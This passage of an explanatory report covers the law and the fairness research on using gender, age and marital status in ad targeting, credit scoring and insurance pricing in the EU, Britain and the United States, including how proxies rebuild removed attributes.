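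Participants noticed that the young versions got more advertisements for video games and fast food, while the older versions got more for healthcare and financial help. Some appreciated relevant advertising, many were uncomfortable with how easily systems worked out personal details, and a few were resigned. One woman said she would now wonder whether an advertisement targeted her because of her attributes.

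The tool doesn't prove that a website used anyone's age. The invented people also had different browsing histories, so an advertiser could have reacted to those without estimating age. Participants sometimes judged that an advertisement was aimed at women because it was pink or showed a woman, which may reflect their own stereotypes more than the targeting. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool changed anyone's attitude.

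An explanation alone may also not satisfy people. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 regular Facebook users, who mostly wanted an explanation when something unfamiliar appeared in their recommendations. They wanted it to be short and free of technical language, and they also wanted some control so that they could correct the system.

### What European data protection law allows

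The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so it applies to what a company guesses about people as well as what they tell it. Two of its principles address unexpected use. A company must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with that purpose. It must also limit itself to the data necessary for that purpose (data minimisation).

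The EU's Court of Justice applied data minimisation to gender in January 2025. The French railway company SNCF Connect required customers who bought tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, complained to the French data protection authority, which found nothing wrong, but the Court held that a railway doesn't need to know passengers' titles to carry them and can write to them politely with a greeting that suits everyone. It added that the company could not rely on its commercial interest if it had not told customers about that interest, if the title was not strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, for instance because of the risk of discrimination over gender identity. The Court did not rule on companies that guess a customer's gender, but if they don't need a title to send friendly marketing emails, it is hard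 to see why they would need to guess one.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally may not process these without explicit consent or another specific justification. Gender, age and marital status are not among them, though the line is less clear for marital status because a spouse's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. For that reason, the EU Court of Justice held in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that publishing the name of a spouse or partner counted as processing sensitive data. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI assistants, defines sensitive information more broadly and includes a category for romantic relationships that covers spouses, partners and breakups.

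People also have a right to object to profiling. If a company profiles someone for direct marketing, it must stop when they object, whatever its reasons. If it profiles them for another purpose on the basis of its legitimate interests, it may continue only if it can show compelling grounds. The right is of little use to people who don't know they have been profiled.

Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a loan has such an effect, but choosing which shoes to advertise normally doesn't. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

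In December 2023, the Court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. For years, credit agencies could argue that they only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling did not ban scoring or the use of any particular feature. An agency that used age would have to meet the conditions of Article 22, but the article would not require it to leave age out.

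In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the assessor had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. The assessor could, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The unmarried borrower in this report's invented example would learn from such an explanation that she would have got the loan if she had been married.

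The right to correct inaccurate data is harder to apply to an estimate. A company must correct a file that lists a male customer as a woman. But if the file gives him a 64% chance of being a woman, the company can reply that this is a sound estimate for someone with his viewing history.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including wording that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act keeps the strict limits on automated decisions only for those that use special categories of data. Age isn't one of those categories, so the limits don't apply to a British lender that scores people by age, though it must still tell applicants about the decision and let them contest it before a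 human.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, adds rules for online platforms. They may not show advertisements based on profiling with special categories of data, or profile users for advertising when they are reasonably certain that those users are minors. The Act does not ban profiling adults by gender, age or marital status. It requires platforms to tell people the main factors behind each advertisement they see, and to explain in their terms and conditions how their recommender systems rank items. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. But a woman who wants suggestions based on the films she has watched and not on her gender has no right to them under the Act.

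## What does anti-discrimination law forbid, and does it match public opinion?

Anti-discrimination law restricts what companies may do because of particular attributes, such as sex, in particular settings, whereas data protection law applies to almost any kind of personal information. What is forbidden therefore varies by attribute, industry and country. An American lender may not use an applicant's sex in a credit score, but a car insurer in most American states may charge women and men different prices. A Dutch insurer may not set different prices for women and men, but it may charge a 20-year-old more than a 40-year-old.

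### Sex and marital status in American lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every part of a credit transaction, from the application form to the interest rate. Congress passed it in 1974 and two years later added age, race, religion and national origin to the prohibited grounds for discrimination (U.S. Code, 2011). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B.

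The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* prohibits lenders from considering sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits it. It makes no exception for lenders whose figures show that men default more often. The invented lender that added 0.2 to every man's risk score would break the law even if the 0.2 were accurate.

Marital status is more complicated because a lender sometimes has a legitimate reason to know it. State law may give a borrower's spouse a share in a house offered as security, which affects what the lender could recover after a default. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* therefore allows lenders to ask about marital status for joint loans and loans secured on property, but only using the terms "married", "unmarried" and "separated". For an unsecured loan in one person's name, the lender may ask only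 if the applicant lives in a community property state or relies on property in one to repay. In those states, most of what either spouse acquires during a marriage belongs to both.

Even when lenders are allowed to ask about marital status, they must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. They can use the answer to work out their own legal rights, but not to add 0.3 to the risk score of every unmarried applicant.

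Several other rules address complaints from the 1970s. A lender may not use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children. If it considers credit history, it must count accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse. It must also consider accounts in a former spouse's name if the applicant asks and can show that they reflect her own creditworthiness. This last rule helps a separated woman whose payments built up her husband's record.

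Regulation B also restricts some specific proxies. A lender may not discount income because it comes from part-time work, or mark applicants down because their only job is part-time. It may consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home, but not whether the telephone listing is in the applicant's name. Luo and colleagues' participants, who probably didn't know about this rule, objected to a similar field in German data.

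### When may an American lender use age?

Age is a protected attribute in American lending, but a credit score may still include it if the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". This means the lender must base the system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, develop it to assess creditworthiness for legitimate business reasons, build and test it with accepted statistical methods, and keep checking that it still predicts well.

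The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also forbids scores that count age against "elderly" applicants, defined as those aged 62 or older. Suppose a lender's data support 5 points for applicants under 30, 20 points for those aged 30 to 61, and 12 points for those aged 62 or older. The lender may give the youngest group 5 points, but it must give the oldest at least 20.

A lender may also use a separate formula for applicants in their twenties. The CFPB doesn't treat this as scoring applicants on their age, as long as the formula for everyone else covers a wide age range that includes the elderly.

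Loan officers who decide case by case have less freedom. They may not refuse someone for being 60, but they may ask how long the applicant has until retirement and whether their retirement income will cover the payments. They may also consider that a young applicant has had little time to build up years in a job. The Italian loan officers raised much the same points.

### The end of the effects test

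Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". Suppose a lender requires two years of unbroken employment. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are otherwise qualified, 850 men and 650 women meet the requirement. The women's approval rate is 76% of the men's. Kumar and colleagues explain that courts use this kind of ratio in employment cases, and that an often-cited benchmark is 80%. The lender would have had to show that it needed the requirement, and a rejected woman could have answered that counting total years worked would serve the same purpose.

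Under the amended regulation, this claim can succeed only if the lender chose or applied the requirement as a proxy in order to favour men or disadvantage women. A lender that adopted the requirement because it predicts repayment is not liable on this claim, even if a less harmful rule would predict repayment just as well.

The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog by lawyers who follow the industry, reports that fair-housing groups and two analytics companies had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considered the case. Both sides are due to finish submitting written arguments on 12 January 2027. As of December 2026, lenders are working under the amended rule, and nobody knows whether it will last. The blog suggests that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the wording on which disparate-impact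 claims usually depend.

The change may matter less for ordinary credit scores than for new kinds of data. According to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had successfully challenged a credit score for disparate impact by 2022, partly because regulators interpreted "business need" broadly. Mortgage borrowers can also use the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under it. That Act covers sex but not age or marital status.

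Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received on its proposal opposed it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026). The comments don't measure public opinion, since organised groups and people with strong views are much more likely to write to a regulator. There seems to be no representative survey of Americans' views on the change.

### Car insurance in the United States

The lending rules don't apply to insurance prices, which the states regulate. California treats gender, age and marital status differently from one another. On 1 January 2019, it barred insurers from using gender to set car insurance prices. In the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019), the commissioner at the time said prices should depend on factors within a driver's control. The state also bars the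 use of age but requires insurers to count years of driving experience, so a 40-year-old who has just learned to drive counts as a beginner.

California has let insurers use marital status as an optional pricing factor since 1996. In 2022 a group of unmarried drivers sued the state's insurance commissioner, saying they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers. They did not dispute that marital status was related to the risk of a claim. They argued that California had added marital status to its main civil rights law in 2005, and that insurers must obey that law.

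The drivers lost in July 2026, when the California Court of Appeal decided *Ison v. Lara* (2026). The majority cited a clause under which the civil rights law confers no right that another law limits. It upheld the 1996 regulation because the regulation was already in force when the legislature added marital status to the civil rights law. One of the three judges disagreed, according to Egelko's *Car insurers can set higher rates for drivers who are unmarried*.

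The commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had defended the regulation in that case, but two months after winning, he proposed abolishing it. "The price of your auto insurance should be based on how you drive," he said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). These positions are consistent, because a commissioner can believe that a regulation is lawful but bad.

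In 1985 Montana became the only state to bar sex and marital status from the pricing of every kind of insurance, but its legislature repealed the law in 2021. A judge upheld the repeal in March 2026. The judge held that the state constitution gives special protection to sex but not to marital status, so the state needed only a legitimate reason for letting insurers use marital status (Sellers, 2026, *Married drivers can get a discount says Montana*).

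Few other states bar the use of gender or marital status in car insurance. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) listed Hawaii, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and, with large exceptions, Michigan as barring gender, in addition to California and Montana. Sources disagree about which states bar marital status. Kiplinger's *A California Court Just Upheld Higher Insurance Rates for Single Drivers* names only Massachusetts and Hawaii, while Sellers adds Michigan and Pennsylvania. Hawaii's unusually strict law also bars the use of age and length of driving experience.

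Texas and Rhode Island took a narrower approach in 2025. They barred insurers from raising a customer's price solely because the customer's spouse had died, but did not restrict other uses of marital status in pricing. Legislators evidently found it easier to agree on protecting widowed customers than on protecting single customers in general.

### Sex in European insurance: the Test-Achats ruling

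An EU directive of 2004 requires equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, including loans and insurance. It banned insurers from charging different premiums by sex, but let member states keep the practice if sex was a determining factor in the risk and the insurer had relevant and accurate statistics. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

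In March 2011 the Court struck down the exemption on fairly narrow grounds, with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that equal treatment requires companies to treat people in comparable situations alike. By making equal premiums the general rule, the EU's legislators had already accepted that women and men buying insurance are in comparable situations. They could have phased the rule in, but an exemption with no end date could defeat the purpose of equal premiums.

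The Court did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong, or hold that EU law would have required equal premiums if the legislators had never chosen them. Juliane Kokott, whose advisory opinion the Court considered before ruling, went further. She thought insurers used sex mainly because it was easy to record, as a substitute for habits and circumstances that actually affect risk, and she compared this to using race.

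Insurers can still use a feature that affects risk in its own right, even if it is related to sex. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling give the example of engine size, which remains allowed in car insurance although men tend to drive more powerful cars. Insurers may not use a feature only as a proxy for sex. If a neutral feature puts women at a particular disadvantage, the insurer must show that using it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. European law thus still allows the kind of claim that the CFPB has removed from Regulation B.

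### Age and marital status in Europe

EU law bans age discrimination in employment but has no general ban for goods and services. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to fill the gap, but member states failed to agree on it. Even that draft would have allowed financial companies to use age if it was a key factor in assessing risk and they had relevant data.

National laws differ on the use of age. Dutch equal treatment law does not cover age in the sale of services, so Dutch car insurers can use it freely. Britain's Equality Act 2010 does cover age in services, but financial companies may use age to assess risk if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. Both countries have the looser treatment of age found in American lending law, but not its special protection for applicants over 62.

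Marital status gets much less attention in EU law. The 2004 directive covers sex, so a woman could argue that a rule about marriage indirectly disadvantages women, but no general EU rule bans charging single people more. Dutch law protects civil status in services. The British Act protects it only in other settings, mainly employment, and a British insurer may charge unmarried drivers more. In the United States, an unmarried applicant is better protected when borrowing money than when insuring a car, while protection in Europe depends on the country.

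### How the Finnish tribunal reasoned

Finland's law is broader than those of most of its neighbours. Its Non-Discrimination Act covers age, language and other personal characteristics in services as well as employment, and a separate act covers gender. The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal could therefore consider together all four features that counted against the man Svea Ekonomi refused in 2015: his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence.

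The lender, Svea Ekonomi, argued that it had applied statistics about credit risk. The tribunal's objection did not depend on whether those statistics were accurate. Finnish consumer law required lenders to judge a borrower's ability to repay from information about income and other financial circumstances, but Svea Ekonomi had relied on group averages. Its legal duty to check creditworthiness could not justify this, because that duty required it to assess the man individually. Its financial interests could not justify it either.

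The tribunal therefore banned the practice in March 2018 as direct discrimination. The lender would have to pay the fine only if it continued the practice, and the tribunal had no power to award the man compensation.

It is less clear how the tribunal would have ruled if the lender had studied his income and debts thoroughly and then made a small adjustment for age. Finnish law can allow different treatment by age if the aim is acceptable and the means are proportionate, and a small adjustment might pass that test. An adjustment for gender would be much harder to defend. The decision is therefore strong authority against replacing a financial assessment with group averages, but weaker authority against using age at all.

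### New European rules for credit scoring

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, passed in 2023, extends something close to the Finnish approach across the Union. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. They may not use data from social networks.

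The directive also prohibits discrimination in the conditions for getting credit on any ground covered by Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's list includes sex, age and language. It doesn't name marital status, but it begins with "such as", so courts may add to it. Lenders can still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A lender might be able to justify a shorter loan for an 80-year-old, but a surcharge for being single looks much harder to defend. Courts have not yet had time to settle either point.

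If an automated system helped with the assessment, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give their own view and have a person review the decision.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and supervise credit models, but it does not prohibit the models from using sex, age or marital status. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that price life and health insurance, though not car insurance. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must monitor the system, tell applicants that they are using it, and assess its likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

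When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. It is also uncertain which credit scores count as AI. The Commission's guidelines suggest that some simple, long-established statistical methods fall outside the Act. The invented lender's formula is very simple, with only four weights, so it may fall outside too.

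### Two principles that can conflict

These rules rest on two ideas about what makes discrimination wrong. The first, anticlassification, is that institutions should not sort people by attributes such as sex or race. The second, antisubordination, is that they should not keep a disadvantaged group in a worse position, whatever criteria they use. Owen Fiss, an American law professor, set out an influential early version of antisubordination in 1976.

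Anticlassification explains why a ban on using sex protects the man in rural Finland as much as any woman. It is also fairly easy to enforce when the attribute is an input to the model, because an investigator can switch the applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. Its weakness is that a lender can obey it and still turn away far more women than men, for example by requiring unbroken employment.

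Antisubordination deals with that problem directly, but it requires hard judgements about which groups count as disadvantaged and how much a lender must give up to help them. It also does very little for the Finnish man, because men as a group are not shut out of credit. His complaint would have to rest on his language or his rural address.

The two principles often support the same rule. Under either one, lenders were wrong to make single women find a male co-signer. The principles conflict when an institution has to take account of an attribute to help a disadvantaged group, as in a lending programme for women. American law has long allowed special credit programmes for people with particular social needs, but the CFPB's 2026 rule stops companies from using sex or race to decide who qualifies for one. European law, by contrast, lets member states adopt measures to make up for disadvantages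 linked to sex.

A less obvious conflict arises when an institution changes a neutral rule because of its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employment case that the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court ruled that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment, unless the city had strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

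One could say the same of a lender that replaces "two years of unbroken employment" with "total years worked" so that more women qualify. The comparison seems weak to me if the lender makes the change before anyone applies.

The firefighters had already passed an exam and lost the promotions they expected, while no applicant has a claim to a rule that the lender hasn't used yet. The new rule would also treat a man and a woman with the same working life identically.

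American rules on age in lending don't fit neatly with either anticlassification or antisubordination. They let lenders classify people by age, which anticlassification would forbid. They protect only the group over 62, which resembles antisubordination, except that young applicants, who have the shortest credit records, get no such protection.

### Where law and opinion differ

The table compares the law with survey results for the same attribute and setting. Scores out of 5 are average fairness ratings, with 3 as the midpoint. Percentages are the shares of respondents who found a use fair or acceptable. An empty cell means a brief search found no representative survey.

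| Attribute | Setting | Legal position in December 2026 | Surveyed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | US lending | Barred | 1.94 out of 5 (2019) |
| Gender | US car insurance | Allowed in most states | 42% (2023) |
| Gender | Dutch car insurance | Barred | 1.73 out of 5 (published 2025) |
| Gender | EU lending | Barred | |
| Gender | Advertising for ordinary goods | Generally allowed | Germany 64%, US 74% (2019) |
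| Age | US lending | Allowed in a sound credit score, but not against people aged 62 or over | |
| Age | US car insurance | Allowed in most states | 66% (2012) |
| Age | Dutch car insurance | Allowed | 2.76 out of 5 (published 2025) |
| Age | EU lending | Depends on national law and on objective justification | |
| Age | Advertising for ordinary goods | Generally allowed for adults | Germany 59%, US 70% (2019) |
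| Marital status | US lending | Same standards for married and unmarried applicants | |
| Marital status | US car insurance | Allowed in most states | 41% (2023) |
| Marital status | EU lending and insurance | No specific EU-wide ban; national laws vary | |
| Marital status | Advertising for ordinary goods | Generally allowed | Germany 39%, US 62% (2019) |

Law and public opinion match most closely on gender in lending. They differ most clearly on marital status in American car insurance. Most states let insurers use it, although it was the least accepted factor in the 2023 survey. Most states also let them use gender, which was the second least accepted.

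Sometimes the law is stricter than public opinion. California does not let car insurers use age, which two thirds of Americans considered fair in 2012. Hawaii also bars insurers from using length of driving experience, which 74% considered fair in the same survey and which is plainly relevant to driving.

A mismatch between the law and public opinion doesn't prove that the law is wrong, because anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect people from treatment that a majority finds acceptable. In 1970, for example, many Americans presumably thought it normal for a bank to ask a woman for her husband's signature. Surveys are more useful for showing where a practice lacks the public support that companies claim for it.

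Anti-discrimination law also leaves out much of what people object to. Kiviat's respondents thought it about as unfair for a lender to use grocery purchases or web browsing as to use gender. Yet Regulation B lets American lenders consider any information they obtain, with specific exceptions, as long as they don't use it to discriminate on a prohibited ground such as sex. A lender may therefore score shopping habits unless it is using them as a deliberate stand-in for a prohibited ground. A lender covered by the new European directive would first have to show that grocery purchases are relevant, necessary and proportionate to the loan decision.

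## Does removing the attribute make decisions fairer?

The simplest way for a lender to obey a ban on using applicants' sex is to delete that field and build the model without it. This determines what goes into the model, but not who gets a loan or at what price. If women and men with the same finances default at different rates, a model that can't tell them apart will overestimate one group's risk and underestimate the other's.

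### The same applicants with and without gender

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the same income apply to a lender for the same loan, and the lender knows only their income and gender. In its past records, 4% of women and 8% of men at this income defaulted. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 5%.

A model that uses gender predicts a 4% risk of default for every woman and 8% for every man, so the lender approves all 1,000 women and refuses all 1,000 men. If gender is removed, the model predicts the average, 6%, for everyone, and the lender refuses all 2,000 applicants. The change denies loans to 960 women who would have repaid and doesn't help any of the men, who are refused either way.

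The mix of applicants also matters. If four in five are women, the average drops to 4.8% and the blind lender approves everyone, including men whom the aware model would have turned away. A woman's chance of a loan then depends on how many men apply, even though the rule is meant to stop lenders from judging her by her sex.

When a lender adjusts its interest rates instead of refusing people, removing gender from its model shifts money from one group to the other. If funds cost the lender 5% and defaulters repay nothing, a lender that uses gender breaks even by charging women 9.4% and men 14.1%, while a lender that ignores it charges everyone 11.7%. On a one-year loan of 5,000 dollars, each woman pays about 116 dollars more and each man about 121 dollars less when the lender ignores gender.

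If the rates are reversed, so that 8% of women and 4% of men default, the aware lender approves every man and no woman. With equal numbers of applicants, the blind lender still refuses everyone. If it prices by risk instead, women pay 121 dollars less and men 116 dollars more than they would under gender-aware pricing. A ban on using gender therefore tends to help whichever group defaults more often, rather than women in particular, and with a strict cut-off it may help nobody.

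Neither model is fair to every individual. With the original rates, the aware model refuses 920 men who would have repaid, because other men defaulted. The blind model makes reliable women pay for some of the men's defaults. Which seems worse depends on whether one cares more that lenders don't classify people by sex or that each person pays for the risk they appear to pose.

In medicine, removing an attribute from a model can hurt both the patients whose risk it then underestimates and those whose risk it overestimates. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues removed race and ethnicity from their model of diabetes risk, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a screening that would probably have benefited them, and about 9% of White patients got one that was not worth the trouble. Patients have little to gain from a wrong estimate, whereas a risky borrower may be glad if a lender underestimates the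 risk.

### How other features rebuild gender

Real lenders know more about applicants than their income. Suppose the invented lender also learns who holds a loyalty card from a certain cosmetics chain. Of the 1,000 women, 800 have the card, and so do 200 of the 1,000 men. Women with the card default as often as women without it, and the same is true of men, so the card helps predict repayment only because it indicates gender.

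With the original default rates, 32 of the 800 women and 16 of the 200 men who have the card default. That is 4.8% of the 1,000 cardholders, so the lender approves cardholders. Of the 1,000 people without the card, 8 women and 64 men default, or 7.2%, so the lender refuses people without the card.

| Model | Women approved | Men approved | Women refused who would have repaid | Men refused who would have repaid |
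|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware (income and gender) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 920 |
| Blind (income only) | 0 | 0 | 960 | 920 |
| Blind (income and card) | 800 | 200 | 192 | 736 |

The card received weight in the formula because it improved the predictions, and it improved them only by separating most of the women from most of the men, although nobody designed the model to infer gender. The result is closer to that of the model that uses gender, but the lender now refuses 200 women who are as safe as the 800 it approves. If men's and women's default rates were swapped, the card would count against its holders, and the lender would approve 800 men and 200 women.

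A second clue makes the guess much more accurate. Suppose another feature is as common among women and as rare among men as the card, and is unrelated to the card within each group. Then 640 women and only 40 men have both, so 94% of the people with both are women. A lender with hundreds of weak clues can come close to the aware model's decisions without using gender as an input.

The Federal Reserve's test, which looks at women and men separately, would show that the card is a proxy for gender. Many features are harder to judge. Part-time work, for example, may partly indicate a person's gender and partly how steady their income is, and a lender that drops it loses both kinds of information.

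A lender can also include gender when it fits the formula and then give every applicant the same value for it, halfway between the values for men and women. The card then gets no weight, because gender already explains the difference. But everyone's predicted risk returns to 6%, so the lender again refuses all 2,000 applicants. The lender has to know which past borrowers were women to use either remedy.

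### Training with gender but deciding without it

Some developers want a model that approves women and men at similar rates without using gender to assess applicants. They use gender during training to steer the model towards similar approval rates, then leave it out when assessing new applicants. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), call these methods disparate learning processes and show how they can reintroduce the different treatment they are meant to avoid.

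In the simplest case, the other features reveal gender completely. Let x stand for those features and z for gender, with z = g(x) for some calculation g. A developer can then rewrite any rule f(x, z) that uses gender as f(x, g(x)). The new rule takes only x as its input, so it is formally blind to gender, but it makes exactly the same decisions. A flexible enough training method can produce such a rule without anyone intending it.

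The other features usually reveal gender only in part, so the model treats members of the same group unequally. In an artificial hiring example by Lipton and colleagues, an ordinary model hired people based on their work experience, and it hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A model trained to close this gap also used hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, but the share of correct decisions fell from 96% to 74%. The second model rejected some short-haired women whom the first would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the first would have rejected.

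Lipton and colleagues also prove that an employer who wants to hire a certain share of women makes the fewest mistakes by using gender openly. The most accurate method is to rank applicants by their predicted chance of success and set separate cut-offs for women and men. The additional women hired are then the best qualified of those who would otherwise have been rejected. A model that uses hair as a proxy for gender can match this accuracy only if it makes the same decisions.

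The proof assumes that the records of past success are correct. If biased managers wrote those records, an accurate model mostly reproduces their opinions. Separate cut-offs for women and men would break American lending law, so an American lender can't simply adopt the better method.

### A blind lender that charged women too much

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that resembles the invented one. The researchers audited a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement and leaves gender and race out of its model. Their main data set covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included each borrower's monthly repayments and all the information the lender had used to estimate risk. The platform had inferred gender and race from borrowers' names to check for bias.

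The audit used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. A lender that judges risk accurately charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults, so loans to women and to men should earn about the same return. If loans to women earn more, the lender has charged women too much for their risk. Default rates alone can't show this, because they can differ between groups even when the lender has judged every applicant's risk correctly.

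| Borrowers | Defaulted | Average yearly cost of the loan (APR) | Lender's yearly return | Change in approval rate with an aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% | about +1.5 points |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% | about −0.5 points |
| Black borrowers | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% | about −3 points |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same. The lender's return was between 8.3% and 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

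Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for why loans to women earned more than loans to men. A cautious lender may want a higher return on riskier loans, but men were the riskier group, so caution should have made loans to men more profitable. Men might be better at shopping around for a low rate, but loans to women still earned more when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had taken the lender's first offer.

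That left the blind model, which did not use gender or race, as the most likely cause. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a blind model from the same information. It predicted men's defaults about right, slightly overestimated women's and clearly underestimated those of Black borrowers. Adding gender and race corrected these errors but barely improved how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. Its ranking score rose from 0.665 to 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a lender that checked only this score would have missed the error for women.

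An aware model would have raised the average yearly cost by about 0.3 points for men and 0.8 points for Black borrowers. Women's average would have stayed about the same, so they would have gained mainly through more approvals. (The average may hide some savings, because the newly approved women would probably have been among the riskier ones.)

The same policy of leaving attributes out worked against women and in favour of Black borrowers, whom American lenders excluded for generations. People who think prices should match risk have to count both effects as errors. Someone who cares mainly about disadvantaged groups could object to the harm to women and accept the advantage to Black borrowers, although a loan may not help a borrower who can't repay it.

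The audit covers one lender and the prices it charged, so it cannot show whether the lender refused people unfairly. It also does not explain why women were lower credit risks than their financial records suggested. Coots and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that some groups may have more family or friends who can help in a bad month. A lender would find this support hard to measure directly, and many applicants would resent being asked about it.

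### Marital status and parenthood in Spanish microloans

The American audit did not cover age or marital status. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) examined both in *Fair Models in Credit*, using data on 129,457 people who borrowed up to 700 euros from an online lender in Spain between 2013 and 2019. They trained a model to predict repayment from 376 features, including bank transactions and the applicant's type of device. They left out gender, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children, then checked whom the model would have approved.

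The last column of the table compares people whose loans turned out the same way. It averages the approval gap among those who repaid and the gap among those who defaulted. A minus sign means the model approved fewer people from the group named first.

| Groups compared | Share who repaid | Gap in approvals (points) | Gap among people with the same outcome (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 65% and 64% | +0.3 | +0.9 |
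| Under 25 and older | 64% and 65% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Single parents and others | 59% and 65% | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Single and married | 64% and 66% | −4.9 | −4.4 |
| Divorced and married | 64% and 66% | −8.2 | −6.6 |

Leaving gender out did not create a noticeable gap between women and men here, but there was a gap by marital status. Although divorced borrowers repaid almost as often as married ones, the model would have approved them at a rate 8.2 percentage points lower. Across all 16,258 divorced borrowers, that is about 1,330 fewer approvals. Kim and colleagues count any gap below 10 points as fair, but this threshold is a convention and would probably not reassure the people affected.

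The researchers found larger gaps when they combined two attributes. The gap between married borrowers under 25 and older married borrowers with the same outcome was 15.1 points, although age alone had made almost no difference. Among borrowers under 25, single parents were 12.1 points behind the others. A lender that checked its results only by age or only by marital status would miss these gaps.

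These gaps do not prove that the model judged anyone wrongly. Only 52% of young married borrowers repaid, compared with 66% of older ones, and when groups differ that much in risk, even an accurate model will usually refuse more of the reliable people in the riskier group. Differences in risk explain the gap for divorced borrowers less well, because they repaid as often as single borrowers but the model would have approved fewer of them.

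More data did not widen these gaps, although the loyalty card example might suggest it would. When Kim and colleagues used only the application form and credit bureau records, the approval gap between divorced and married borrowers grew to 12.1 points. The bank and device data apparently helped the model recognise reliable divorced people. The study did not include a model that used marital status, so it can't show whether adding that information would have narrowed the gap further.

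### Rules that allow gender and rules that forbid it

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* compares three sets of legal rules by simulating each on the same loan data, a large public data set from an international online lender. One of the researchers describes the rules in a summary, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022). The lender could collect gender and use it in the model, collect it but not use it as a feature, or neither collect nor use it.

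Banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination between women and men and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Part of the reason is that in simple statistical models, other features act as proxies for gender, as in the loyalty card example. In machine learning models, the researchers traced the problem to how developers choose and combine features to improve predictions. Without gender in the data, developers end up with a different set of features.

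A lender that may collect gender but not use it as a feature can still reduce discrimination. The researchers did this by balancing the numbers of women and men in the training data, and by checking results for both when they chose the model's settings. They reduced discrimination further by estimating each applicant's gender, with almost no loss of accuracy and slightly more profit. Estimating gender would satisfy people who want equal results, but it would alarm those who dislike companies guessing things about them.

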